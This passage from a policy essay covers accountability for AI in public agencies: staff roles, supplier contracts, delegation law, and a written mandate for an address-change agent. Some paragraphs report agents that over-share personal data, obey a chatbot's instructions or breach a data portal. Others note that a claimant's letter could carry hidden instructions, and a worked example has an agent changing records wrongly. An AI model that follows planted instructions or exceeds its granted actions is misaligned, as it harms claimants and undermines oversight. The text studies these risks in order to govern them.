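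The deadline had some effect. The Department of Veterans Affairs had left the question about potential impacts blank for 94 deployed high-impact uses. It later completed the compliance fields for 90 deployed uses and moved four back to pre-deployment or into retirement. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. If these agencies did switch the systems off, the rule stopped non-compliant systems, as a precondition should, but only after they were already running. Outsiders cannot easily check this, and there would be even less evidence of a system that an agency quietly decided never to launch.

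## How do agencies divide the work among staff, managers and suppliers?

Governments mostly ask an agency to name a senior official or an overseer. But a scoring model also needs people to fit it into existing work, keep its data clean, check its results and deal with complaints. If nobody assigns these jobs, they tend to go to whoever works most closely with the software, often the supplier.

### A questionnaire for finding gaps

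*Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) describes three problems that can arise when an organisation introduces decision support. Employees may get new tasks without the training to do them. For example, a caseworker who used to assess files may now have to assess a computer system. Employees may also be responsible for decisions but lack the authority to correct the system behind them. Or managers may leave a responsibility unassigned, which Adensamer and colleagues call a responsibility vacuum. A vacuum is easier to fix than the problem of many hands, because someone only has to notice it and assign the job.

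To help with this, the project team wrote guidelines for employers and works councils and built an online questionnaire called VerA. St. Pölten UAS's *Responsible Use of Algorithms* explains that the name combines the German words for responsibility and algorithms. The Vienna Chamber of Labour, which represents employees, helped pay for the project, which may be why the project focuses so much on staff who are held responsible for a system they did not choose.

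To use VerA, the benefits agency would first list every person or group involved with its fraud model, including the supplier. The answer to each later question is one or more of these names, or "nobody", which is the default. The questions cover four subjects:

- **Tasks.** Who decides whether to introduce the system? Who develops it, fits it into existing work, uses it, secures it, manages its data and evaluates it?
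- **Responsibility.** Who must solve the problem and bear the consequences if the system misses its targets, fits badly into existing work or suffers a security breach, if someone makes a data protection complaint, or if staff use the system wrongly?
- **Authority.** Who can stop the system, change how staff use it, correct its data and order security measures?
- **Communication.** Which of these people can report problems to one another?

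VerA then compares the answers and flags unassigned tasks and responsibilities, missing channels of communication, and evaluators who also have other tasks in the project. It also flags people who are responsible for something they have no task in or no power to change. Suppose the head of investigations is responsible for how well the model fits into her team's work, but only the supplier can change the screens her team uses. The agency would have to give her the power to change them or make someone else responsible.

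*Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2022), a German version of the paper, applies VerA to an imaginary recruitment firm. One of the firm's owners studied computer science, so she manages the data and shares responsibility for security. She is also due to evaluate the system, which VerA flags as a possible conflict of interest. Small agencies probably often have this problem, because the one person who understands a system gets every job connected with it, including evaluating it.

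VerA's questions cover who has a task, but not whether that person has the time or training for it. An agency could enter a name for every question and get a result that shows no problems, without giving anyone time for the work. Adensamer and colleagues describe another problem at the Austrian employment service, which commissioned an algorithm for job placement. Staff had to explain why if they rejected the algorithm's suggestion, but not if they accepted it, so every objection left them less time with the job seeker. VerA would miss this problem because these employees formally had both the task and the authority.

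The pandemic ended plans to test VerA in case studies, so nobody knows whether organisations that use it make fewer mistakes. Still, trying it takes little effort, and answering its questions might have exposed the missing data protection assessment at the Dutch benefits office.

### Who decides what about the fraud model

The table below divides the work on the benefits agency's fraud model. The caseworkers are the agency's investigators, the service manager is the head of investigations, and the agency head is the director. The technical owner is the employee who runs the model and its data inside the agency. D means the person decides, W means they do the work, and C means the others must consult them first.

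| | Caseworker | Service manager | Technical owner | Legal adviser | Agency head | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the purpose | C | W | C | C | D | C |
| Setting the error threshold | C | W | W | C | D | – |
| Testing | W | C | W | C | D | C |
| Reviewing cases | D, W | C | – | – | – | – |
| Handling complaints | W | D | C | C | – | – |
| Changing the model | C | D | W | C | – | W |
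| Switching it off | – | D | W | – | – | – |

Every row has one D, so two people can't each assume the other has decided. The investigator who works on a complaint should not have handled the original case. If a new version of the model would serve a new purpose or raise more false alarms, the decision goes back to the director under the first two rows. Under VerA, the testing row would count as weak because the technical owner helps to test a system they also run. Internal auditors or another agency could repeat the test.

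The director's D for the error threshold is open to dispute. The threshold affects how many blameless households the agency investigates, although it looks like a technical setting and software usually comes with one already set. Suppose the agency checks 5,000 claims, and the 2,500 with the highest scores include 650 wrong ones while the other 2,500 include 350. If investigators checked only the first group, they would miss 350 wrong claims but avoid investigating 2,150 blameless households. Checking the second group therefore means investigating about six blameless households for every wrong claim found. A data scientist can calculate this ratio but has no special authority to say whether it is acceptable.

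The case for letting the head of investigations decide is better, since she knows what an investigation does to a family. However, her superiors probably judge her by the money her team recovers, while the director has to answer to the legislature for both the families and the money. A busy director might sign whatever arrives. The proposal should therefore set out two or three possible thresholds, with the number of households each would affect, so that the director has to choose.

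Agencies may also disagree about who should be able to switch the model off. Investigators will often be the first to notice that something is wrong, and the technical owner is best placed to recognise a fault in the data. But if any of them could stop the model for everyone, it might be stopped for trivial reasons. The director has the rank but may take days to reach. The head of investigations is a reasonable compromise, as long as she has to record her reasons whenever she leaves the model running after a written warning. She can switch it off without consulting anyone. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the technical owner must be able, without the supplier's help, to stop its scores from reaching investigators.

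Restarting the model should be harder than stopping it, because once the model is stopped the agency has time to think and is probably under pressure to resume. The director should decide whether to restart it after the legal adviser and the technical owner have reported what went wrong and how they fixed it. Robodebt's managers paused their scheme, then restarted it after an Ombudsman who had incomplete information cleared it.

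### How named roles work in practice

The evidence from real agencies is discouraging about roles that exist mainly on paper. In *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector*, Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues (2025) reviewed 21 empirical studies, nine of them Scandinavian, to find out what followed from about 75 measures, including audits, training, new roles and ethics boards. They recorded 14 intended gains in accountability but 28 unintended failures. These figures are not a success rate, because researchers may be drawn to cases that went wrong and the reviewers often had to infer causes.

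The review helps explain why similar measures had different results. New roles and boards worked better where the organisation had defined them clearly and supported them in practice. In one employment service, experts validated the system every quarter and its results became fairer. The ethics board for AuroraAI, a Finnish government programme, brought several disciplines together, but the government set it up too late for it to have much influence. Impact assessments improved transparency and privacy during design, but those gains faded during implementation, as organisations put more effort into documentation than into acting on it. Training sometimes backfired by making staff rely more on the AI.

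Gagua and colleagues also found that technical staff often took on responsibility because nobody else had it. Developers set the scope of audits and decided what fairness meant, and in one case a team moved a financial model into healthcare without adapting it. This is a good reason for agencies to decide before launch who sets the error threshold. Otherwise, a developer will probably set it without anyone noticing.

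Maintaining an AI system takes more time than an agency might expect. For *AI-augmented government transformation*, a study led from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Tangi, Rodriguez Müller and Janssen (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI projects in European public administrations. One manager had a team of 30 people for 14 applications, and they spent 65% of their time on maintenance and improvement, equivalent to about 20 full-time staff, or 1.4 per application. The manager said staff had trained a chatbot every day for 18 to 24 months before it was good enough. Other interviewees described new roles for auditors and for subject experts who correct a system's output. One organisation compares each year's output with the previous year's and reviews the legal and ethical risks.

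One team's workload is a poor guide to what the benefits agency would need, but it would be unwise to assume that the technical owner can maintain a model in spare moments. Most of the interviewees were IT managers, so the study has more detail on technical work than on what caseworkers had to give up for the new system. Tangi and colleagues also did not measure whether any of these roles led to better decisions.

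*Fault Lines* draws on 17 interviews conducted in the summer of 2025. It concentrates on British services for children with special educational needs and disabilities, where the law requires an individual plan for each child. Participants described a "liability mismatch", in which the people formally responsible for overseeing AI were not the ones with the authority or ability to act.

The social worker with the faulty Copilot summary was able to act, and presumably caught the mistake because she knew the case. A manager who saw only the summary would have had no reason to doubt it. The story comes from one participant and leaves out what the council did next, which matters because other social workers could receive equally bad summaries. According to *Fault Lines*, councils measured the results of AI mostly by the hours it saved and gave little attention to near misses, complaints or error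 rates. A council that records only hours saved would still count this summary as a success, after subtracting the time she spent correcting it.

The benefits agency should therefore treat a report from its own staff like a complaint from a claimant. An investigator who catches a mistake before it causes harm would tell the head of investigations, who would check whether the same mistake had affected other cases.

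An agency's division of tasks can't cover AI tools that it doesn't know its staff are using. One participant said that council traffic to ChatGPT was growing by well over a thousand users a month, and others described colleagues pasting confidential case notes into public chatbots. One council's policy on responsible use was "buried somewhere" and full of jargon. Several participants partly blamed slow institutions, because staff who wait too long for an approved tool find their own. Trying to settle everything before AI is used may therefore lead to more unsupervised use if it makes approval slow. Agencies could reduce the risk by quickly approving a safe tool for low-stakes work and stating in plain language which data staff may put into it.

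### What the agency needs from its supplier

Several of the people listed in the table can't do their jobs without the supplier's cooperation. The agency should secure that cooperation before it signs the contract, because the supplier has less reason to agree afterwards.

The agency first needs enough access to the model to audit it. Without that access, it can examine the model no better than Eric Loomis could examine COMPAS. At a minimum, the agency should be able to run its past claims through each version of the model and compare the scores with what investigators found. An outside auditor should be able to do the same and publish the error rates, even if the model's workings stay confidential. Canada's directive already requires such access.

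The agency also needs notice of changes early enough to test them. If it checks a new version on 1,000 old claims and investigators need half an hour for each, the test takes 500 hours, or nearly three weeks of full-time work for five people, so a week's notice would be too short. The contract should let the agency keep the old version until the new one passes. It should also require the supplier to report serious incidents promptly, including those at other customers, because a fault that wrongly flags families in one city may well do the same in another.

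Finally, the agency needs the right to leave the contract and take its data and decision records in a form that other software can read, along with enough documentation to explain past decisions to a court. The supplier should keep the service running during the handover at an agreed price. If leaving would halt investigations for a year, the head of investigations can't credibly threaten to switch the model off, even if the table gives them that power.

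Many public bodies lack the bargaining power to insist on such terms. *Fault Lines* reports that Microsoft has held UK public contracts worth more than £1 billion since 2018, nearly three times as much as Palantir, the next-largest supplier. For specialist software, councils choose among a handful of firms, which add their own AI and charge extra for it. One participant described councils as "at the mercy of vendors", because they can ask for a change but can't be sure of getting it in good time.

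Agencies may also lack the skills to use the rights they do obtain, such as a right to audit the model. Only 2% of local public sector staff in the UK have a background in digital technology or data, compared with 6% across the whole public sector. At the local rate, a council with 3,000 employees would have about 60 such staff. Most of them presumably keep existing systems running and may not have time to audit a model.

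Joint purchasing would help with both problems, since suppliers would find it harder to refuse 50 councils that insist on the same audit clause, and those councils could share a team of testers. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, already coordinates joint pilots, and participants praised its checklist for councils considering buying AI. Some councils have built their own tools, which gives them more control but means they have to do the supplier's work as well. A national law could make audit, notice and exit clauses compulsory, so that small councils would not have to negotiate for them.

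### When a supplier limits what the state may do

A supplier may also want a say in how the state uses its product. The benefits agency consults its supplier about the model's purpose but makes the decision itself. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, wanted more than consultation from the Pentagon. It had loosened its terms for national security work but kept two contractual bans, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion.

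In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reports that the government normally reserves this label for foreign adversaries, and that the decision put a $200 million contract at risk.

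The Pentagon has some good arguments for its position. Unlike a company's executives, a government answers to voters and courts for what its armed forces do. Commanders also can't rely on a supplier that might add new conditions during an operation. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer told judges in May there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Anthropic's lawyer replied that a government that doesn't trust a model can stop buying it.

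That reply is convincing about the penalty, but it doesn't settle who should set the limits. Under "any lawful use", the department that wants to use the system is in practice the first to judge what is lawful, and Robodebt's managers got that wrong for years. A supplier's ban can prevent some harm before the courts rule, but it is a fragile protection for the public because the company can relax it, as Anthropic did with some of its other terms, and a competitor may not impose one at all. Limits this important belong in legislation, where neither the agency nor the supplier can change them alone. For less drastic questions, such as whether the fraud model may also score disability claims, the agency and its supplier can list the permitted purposes in the contract and require both signatures to add another.

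The courts have so far disagreed about the penalty. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon's designation was unlawful. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her observation that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which did not suggest a genuine fear of sabotage. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate challenge, holding that it had ample support for treating Claude as a national security risk under a 2018 procurement law.

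Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court did not appear to have decided by early December, so the September ruling stands for now.

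## What changes when an AI agent acts on an agency's behalf?

The benefits agency's fraud model produces one score for each claim, and an investigator decides how to act on it. An AI agent, by contrast, carries out a whole task. When a claimant reports a move, an agent might read the letter, check the population register, change the address on file, find the new rent, recalculate the housing allowance and send a notice, without anyone approving each step. Most of the arrangements described so far assume one output and one person who checks it.

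### Many steps, one reviewer

Suppose a fifth of the agency's 100,000 housing claimants move each year. That makes 20,000 changes of address, or about 80 per working day. If each change takes eight steps and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete about 92% of cases without a mistake, and about 1,500 cases a year will contain at least one.

This calculation treats the steps as independent, which they rarely are. A later step may expose an earlier mistake, for example if the calculator rejects an impossible rent. But the agent may also build on the mistake. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure and then orders far too much or too little stock.

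A reviewer who sees only the final notice may find the calculation correct and not notice that it uses the wrong rent. Checking every step would mean 640 approvals a day. At two minutes each, these would take 21 hours, about as long as doing all 80 cases by hand at 15 minutes each. People who approve hundreds of correct steps in a row also tend to stop reading them.

There may also be less time to correct an agent's mistakes. A wrong fraud score has no effect until an investigator acts on it, but once an agent has changed a record, other systems may use it within minutes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) therefore separates access control, which limits the data a system can reach, from action control, which limits what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do with them. Most agencies have plenty of experience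 with access control.

IMDA makes a related distinction between an agent's action-space, meaning the actions its tools and permissions allow, and its autonomy, meaning how freely it can choose its own steps. An agent that can change payments is more dangerous to a claimant, even if it follows a strict procedure, than one that plans freely but can only read files. The second agent may leak data, but it can't cut anyone's allowance.

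### What governments have tried

Germany's digital ministry launched the Agentic AI Hub on 9 March 2026 with 17 municipalities, ten start-ups and 18 projects. The tasks included housing benefit and naturalisation, according to *Agentic AI Hub* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database. DigitalService, a federally owned company, counted almost 600 applications in two weeks, 400 of them from start-ups. By the end of the three-month pilot, the hub had 20 projects in 19 municipalities, with nine start-ups, according to Langer's *The AI pilot that puts operations first* (2026).

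Langer praises the hub for testing whether projects could run in daily operation, be compared and be reused elsewhere. Those are sensible tests of whether a project can spread, but an agent could pass all of them and still miscalculate some people's housing benefit. Three months is also a short time to find such errors, since some are discovered only on appeal. The ministry evidently plans to expand, since the subtitle of its results report, BMDS's *Deutschland kann KI*, translates as "From piloting to scaling".

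Members of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, asked the government which projects only support staff and which affect steps directly relevant to administrative decisions. The answer has legal consequences because the country's general law on administrative procedure lets software issue a decision alone only where a legal provision allows it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgement. That limit should easily allow an agent to check whether a naturalisation file is complete, but it would not allow one to assess whether the applicant is committed to the constitution.

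The UK government selected Anthropic to build an assistant for GOV.UK, its website, starting with help for jobseekers (Tarre, *Anthropic to build Claude-powered AI assistant for GOV.UK*, 2026). Anthropic describes it as an agentic system that guides people through government processes as well as answering questions. No results seem to have appeared by early December.

Singapore has published more about how it restricts its agents. GovTech, which develops the government's digital services, gave its own staff two coding agents in October 2025 and a third, Claude Code, in April 2026. IMDA reports that in the first phase the agents could work only on less critical systems and could not connect to external tools. During that phase GovTech built central logging and a way for the agents to connect to approved tools, and it is now starting to offer the agents to developers in other agencies. It also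 now lets users run an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where it may execute some commands without asking, because the constant requests for approval were wearing people out. IMDA's account gives no figures for errors or incidents.

In a Singaporean test with Google that is closer to benefits work, an agent operated a web browser to help people apply for social assistance. The testers checked whether it would leave out personal details the application did not need, and in a significant number of cases it included them. According to its logged reasoning, it sometimes considered the details relevant or assumed it had to pass on everything it had received, though IMDA warns elsewhere that such reasoning may not faithfully explain what an agent did. In another part of the test, agents sometimes followed a chatbot's instructions to visit arbitrary web addresses. A claimant's letter could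 similarly carry hidden instructions.

### Approvals that come too rarely

Agencies mostly control software by approving it at set moments. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from six agencies. Separate units or individuals handled data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and they could veto projects. Project teams consulted them at points such as the start of a project, the use of a new kind of data or the move from prototype to wider use. After approval, oversight largely stopped. Interviewees often described the relationship between project teams and compliance units as adversarial, and some reduced the scope of their projects before showing them to those units.

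An agent's work can change without anyone adding a feature. For example, an agent that handles letters about claimants' addresses starts interpreting a legal document when a claimant encloses a court order about who may live in the flat.

The data protection officer can't look at every action either. Schmitz and colleagues argue that consultation between units already takes too many resources and that agents would require far more of it. They would give daily oversight to the department whose work the agent does, leave testing before launch and occasional audits to specialists, and coordinate all of this centrally. The department knows what a normal case looks like, which a security team doesn't. But its staff are often overworked and regard oversight of imperfect tools as a burden, and the tools may influence their judgement. Schmitz and colleagues would therefore keep some oversight at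 the centre.

All six interviewees came from a course on AI that Schmitz coordinated, and they described how their agencies govern digital projects in general. The researchers themselves extended these accounts to AI agents. Their argument is plausible, since a procedure that fails to track ordinary software after approval is unlikely to work for software that acts all day. Interviewees who had worked in mixed teams, with compliance staff helping to steer the project, reported better results.

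### Authority by degrees

The OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026), in *Governing with agentic AI*, describes a person who sets the goal and the boundaries but does not direct each step. The group's members, who work on these questions in their own governments, agree that agents' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. This is not the OECD's official view, but it carries some weight because the members also think agents could be of real value to the public.

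IMDA gives the most practical advice on where to set the boundaries. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presents the framework as non-binding guidance, and most of its case studies come from companies. The framework recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, which should not go ahead if the approver can't be reached. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, so that the log shows who or what changed a record. IMDA prefers limits built into the system to limits written in the agent's instructions, because an agent told not to alter bank details may still do so if it has write access to that field.

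Engin (2025) thinks labels such as "human in the loop" leave out too much. *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)* replaces them with three scales: who decides, how far the process runs without people, and how responsibility for the outcome is distributed. A system can rate high on one scale and low on another. For example, the address agent might do nearly all the work on a case while an official still makes any decision to cut a payment.

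Engin also identifies thresholds at which a gradual change calls for a different kind of oversight. One comes when an agency stops checking every output and starts checking a sample. It then needs a sound sampling method, a tolerable error rate, and triggers for a full review. But sampling does more to inform managers than to protect people. If the benefits agency checked one case in twenty, it would get a fair estimate of how often the agent was wrong, but 95% of the people affected by errors would still have to discover the mistake themselves.

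The scales help reveal drift. A manager might raise the agent's money limit from €60 to €100 and then to €200, each time for a good reason, while the paperwork still describes a human in the loop. Control can also shift back to people. Engin notes that several social media platforms brought back human moderators after their software removed too much content.

Accountability doesn't belong on a scale that runs from people to AI. An agency can gradually let an agent do more, but people keep the duty to answer to a forum. Engin's framework is also hard to apply precisely. She acknowledges that nobody has tracked it across real deployments over time, and that authority, autonomy and accountability have no simple measures.

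### What the law of delegation adds

Officials delegated powers to other people long before they used software, and the law on delegation has settled some of the questions that AI agents raise. An official can generally delegate a power only if the law permits it, and the person who receives it usually can't pass it on.

Australia's Acts Interpretation Act sets the default rules for delegation under federal statutes. An official who can delegate powers cannot delegate the power to delegate. The law treats a delegate's acts as those of the official who delegated the power, and that official can still exercise it personally. If the power depends on the official's opinion or state of mind, the delegate may rely on their own.

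British ministers rely on a looser principle from *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). A company objected that a civil servant, not the minister, had decided to requisition its factory. The Court of Appeal held that civil servants may act in a minister's name, since no minister could attend to everything, and that the minister answers to Parliament for what they do. Lord Greene added that a minister who gave an important matter to someone too junior to handle it well would have to answer for that choice too. An agency head who gives such work to a poorly tested AI agent makes much the same mistake.

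The law allows only a particular official or body to exercise some powers. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s, because the Secretary of State had not personally considered the order that detained him. Finland's constitution allows only public authorities to perform tasks that involve significant public power, so an agency there can't delegate them to a company, whether or not the company uses an AI agent.

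Ordinary delegation law does not provide for a program as a delegate. It assumes that a delegate can form an opinion, refuse an unlawful instruction and face discipline. This can hurt the public when a statute does not cover automation. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax official produced a letter from a computer template and did not check it. The letter appeared to waive interest if the taxpayer paid a lump sum by a certain date, and he paid. Two of three judges held that the tax office had never decided to waive the interest, because nobody there had gone through the mental process of reaching that conclusion. An agency could use the same reasoning to avoid honouring a concession in a letter written by an AI agent.

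A legislature that allows AI agents to act for an agency should state that their authorised acts bind the agency, much as Australian social security law does for decisions by computer. It should also require a named official who understands the agent well enough to answer for it.

IMDA's advice on permissions resembles delegation law. An agent's authority should be narrow, limited in time and not transferable. Users should not give an agent permissions they lack themselves, and the organisation should record what users delegate. The advice against transfer matters because some agents can start other agents and give them part of the job.

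Delegating a power to an AI agent takes more written instruction than delegating it to an official. A short document is enough for an experienced caseworker, who already knows not to send a widow's letters to her late husband's new tenant, but the agency has to foresee far more when it delegates to an agent. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, points out that officials also delegate judgement when they choose what a system should optimise, and that reviewing its outputs later comes too late to reconsider that choice. If the address agent's goal is to close cases quickly, for example, asking claimants fewer questions would serve that goal. The document that gives the agent its authority should therefore state its goal.

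### A written mandate

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose payroll agent is one of IMDA's case studies, uses a document of this kind. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues an authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks and logs anything outside those terms. This is the company's own account, but the method would suit a benefits agency.

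Suppose a statute allows the agency to use an agent for changes of address. (Finnish law would not let one built on a language model decide these cases.) The director might sign this mandate:

| Term | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Record changes of address correctly and pay the right housing allowance. Speed comes second. |
| Permitted actions | Read the claim file and the population register. Change the address. Enter the new rent in the agency's calculator. Send letters from approved templates. |
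| Excluded actions | Changing bank details, closing claims, starting other agents, following instructions found in claimants' documents |
| Money limit | An increase of up to €60 a month per claim, and €2,500 a day in new monthly payments across all claims |
| Steps that need approval | Any reduction, any demand for repayment, any larger increase, and any case involving a court order |
| Log | Every step, with the source used, the old and new values, the agent's version and any approver. The agent can't edit the log. |
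| Owner | The head of claims, by name, with a named deputy |
| Stop procedure | The owner, the deputy or the technical owner can revoke the agent's access at once. Payments continue at the old rate and staff take over the queue. |
| Review date | Three months after launch, or earlier if the supplier changes the model. The mandate lapses after a year unless the director renews it. |

The agency's existing calculator does the arithmetic, so the language model never works out an allowance itself.

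The daily limit catches a fault that the limit per claim would miss. On a normal day the agent might finish 56 of the 80 cases alone and add about €1,400 to monthly payments. If a fault added another €30 to each of those claims, most increases would still be under €60. But the total would reach €3,080, so the agent would stop before the end of the first day.

The other 24 cases go to an official. At ten minutes each, they take four hours, compared with 21 hours for approving every step. Dayos, an American and Singaporean software company, divides its internal IT requests in a similar way. Its agent handles 60% alone, with an audit every two weeks. It proposes a solution for another 30% and doesn't touch the riskiest 10%. The benefits agency can't assume that its own cases will divide this well, and should measure the split in a trial with old letters before it decides how many officials to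 assign.

### One letter, misread

Maria Berg, an imaginary claimant, pays €800 in rent and receives a €400 allowance. In March she writes that her adult son moved out on 1 January and gives his new address so that the agency can send his letters there. The agent takes this to mean that she has moved.

Without a mandate, the agent would quickly change Berg's address, find in the agency's files that the rent for her son's flat is €500, and calculate an allowance of €250. It would then cut her payment by €150 a month, demand €300 back for January and February, and send both notices to the flat. Someone who checked the notices would find the arithmetic correct. Berg might learn of the change only when she couldn't pay her rent.

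Under the mandate, the agent can't reduce the allowance or demand repayment without an official's approval. The official sees the sentence from the letter, the old and new figures, and the population register, which still lists Berg at her old address. She phones Berg, who explains, and the payment stays at €400.

But the agent has already changed the address, because the mandate let it do so without approval or confirmation from the register. The director had allowed this because many people register a move late and a wrong address is easy to correct. However, it is no longer easy to correct once another system has used it. The day before the phone call, the agency's mailing software sent Berg's annual review form to her son's flat, and if she misses the deadline to return it, she could lose the whole allowance.

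The official reports the mistake, and the head of claims revokes the agent's access that afternoon. Because the log records the source for each change, the technical owner can search for every address that the agent changed without a match in the register, and finds 340. Staff call all of them, which takes about 57 hours, and find 21 more that are wrong. They restore the addresses, trace the letters sent to the wrong ones and extend the deadlines. With only a log of final notices, they would not have found the people whose payments had not changed.

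The director then amends the mandate. If the register doesn't confirm a move, the agent must first contact the claimant through the details already on file. Once staff have tested the change on the 340 cases, the director lets the agent resume.

If a new version of the supplier's model caused the misreading, other agencies may have the same problem, and the contract should require the supplier to tell them. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The government had not deployed the agent, but the delay shows why duties to notify matter, since officials can't limit the damage from a breach they don't know about.

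In Berg's case, the official is responsible for how carefully she read the request, and the head of claims for how quickly he stopped the agent and found the other 21 people. The agency owes Berg a correction, and compensation if the misdirected form cost her money. The director is responsible for the gap in the mandate, because she signed a document that let the agent change someone's address based on a single letter.

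## Must the arrangement come first, or can it be worked out in use?

The director who signed the address agent's mandate did not foresee that the agent would change Maria Berg's address because of a letter about her son. Perhaps she should have thought harder before the launch, or perhaps nobody would have found the gap until the agent read real letters. Much of the disagreement about timing is about how often an agency could have foreseen such gaps.

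### What an agency can't add later

Siân Berry, a Green member of the UK Parliament, wants the arrangement to come first. In a foreword to Mackenzie-Gray Scott's paper on public sector AI, she complains that "powerful systems are deployed first and questioned — if at all — only later". Auditors have a more practical reason for wanting the same order. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) attributes most real incidents to poor governance, and argues that systems discriminate because "no process required fairness validation before deployment", not because bias is impossible to fix. Auditors have a financial interest in such checks, but the Dutch childcare model, which was launched without a data protection assessment, fits their explanation.

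Some harm is permanent. The Dutch state could repay parents, but it couldn't give children back the years they had spent in care. Evidence can also be lost. If officials don't record why they labelled a parent grossly negligent, no later inquiry can recover the reason. And once every investigator sees a fraud score, the agency can no longer measure how well investigators perform without one.

Leaving also gets harder as experienced staff retire, the budget starts to assume the savings, and the supplier's bargaining position improves. Mackenzie-Gray Scott worries that systems will become entrenched in public services even if they are unsuitable. *Administration by algorithm* (Bannister and Connolly, 2020) describes a school district in Houston that used a company's software to help decide which teachers to promote or dismiss. Nobody in the district could explain the results, and the company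 refused to let experts examine how the system worked. A contractual right of access would have helped.

### What only use can teach

The case for starting sooner is that some problems appear only in practice. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, argues that fair systems will take trial and error, and therefore mistakes: "You have to pay that cost." He was discussing the Amsterdam welfare experiment covered in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). *Fault Lines* similarly treats responsibility as a continuous process, because fixed ethical principles often fail in complicated real cases. The UK government advises councils to "Scan > Pilot > Scale", which means trying a tool on a small scale and extending it if it works.

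Waiting to use AI also harms people. More than half of Amsterdam's investigations into welfare applications find no wrongdoing, and applicants may wait longer for money they need while officials investigate. Chen asks, "Why do we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents?" The question is a good one, but nobody knows before a trial whether the AI would do better, so his argument supports a careful trial much more than a full launch.

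The two sides are partly talking about different responsibilities. The benefits agency can adjust its reviewers' hours, its error threshold or the wording of its letters after a month's experience, and will probably do it better then. But other parts of the arrangement have to come first. The agency can't recreate missing logs or a missing comparison later, and if it leaves a right to inspect the model out of the contract, it may never obtain one. From the first day, someone also has to be able to stop the system, and claimants need a way to complain.

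### Staff who have already started

Public sector workers already use general AI tools, so it is too late to settle everything in advance. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public sector workers in the UK, the US, South Africa and seven EU countries. In the EU group, 65% had used generative AI at work, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. In the UK, use had risen to 55%, from 22% in the team's 2023 survey.

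These figures probably overstate use, since the participants came from an online panel and may be unusually comfortable with technology. Some may also not know what their employer has approved. And using a tool that an employer hasn't adopted doesn't necessarily break a rule. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites better evidence of rule-breaking from a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in all kinds of work. In that study, 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing their use of it.

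This is a serious problem for the strong form of the claim, that no system should go into use without an arrangement. If a ministry spends two years perfecting its rules for language models, its staff choose the tools and judge the risks on their own in the meantime.

But publishing rules quickly doesn't ensure that staff know about them. The UK government issued a framework for generative AI in January 2024, and over a year later only 8% of the British respondents had heard of it. Frontline workers used generative AI slightly more than their colleagues and knew less about the guidelines. Esnaashari and colleagues recommend passing on guidance through supervisors and training, and attaching it to the tools. A warning that appears when a caseworker pastes in a claimant's file would probably be more effective than a document on a website.

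Most of this use is for emails, reports and other paperwork, and the least common is for work directly with the public. An agency therefore still has time to settle who answers for AI in decisions about claimants, even if it's too late to do so for emails.

### A pilot that ended

Amsterdam's experiment, Smart Check, is the best-documented attempt to follow the recommended order. Caseworkers picked out the welfare applications that needed investigation, and the city wanted a model to do this. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and earlier benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose predictions are easy to explain.

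The city settled a good deal before the pilot. According to *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's public entry on the model, one enforcement officer would check whether a flagged application needed investigation, another would investigate, and someone in a different department would make the decision. Staff would have training and written instructions to help them avoid relying too much on the model. The city also carried out data protection and human rights assessments.

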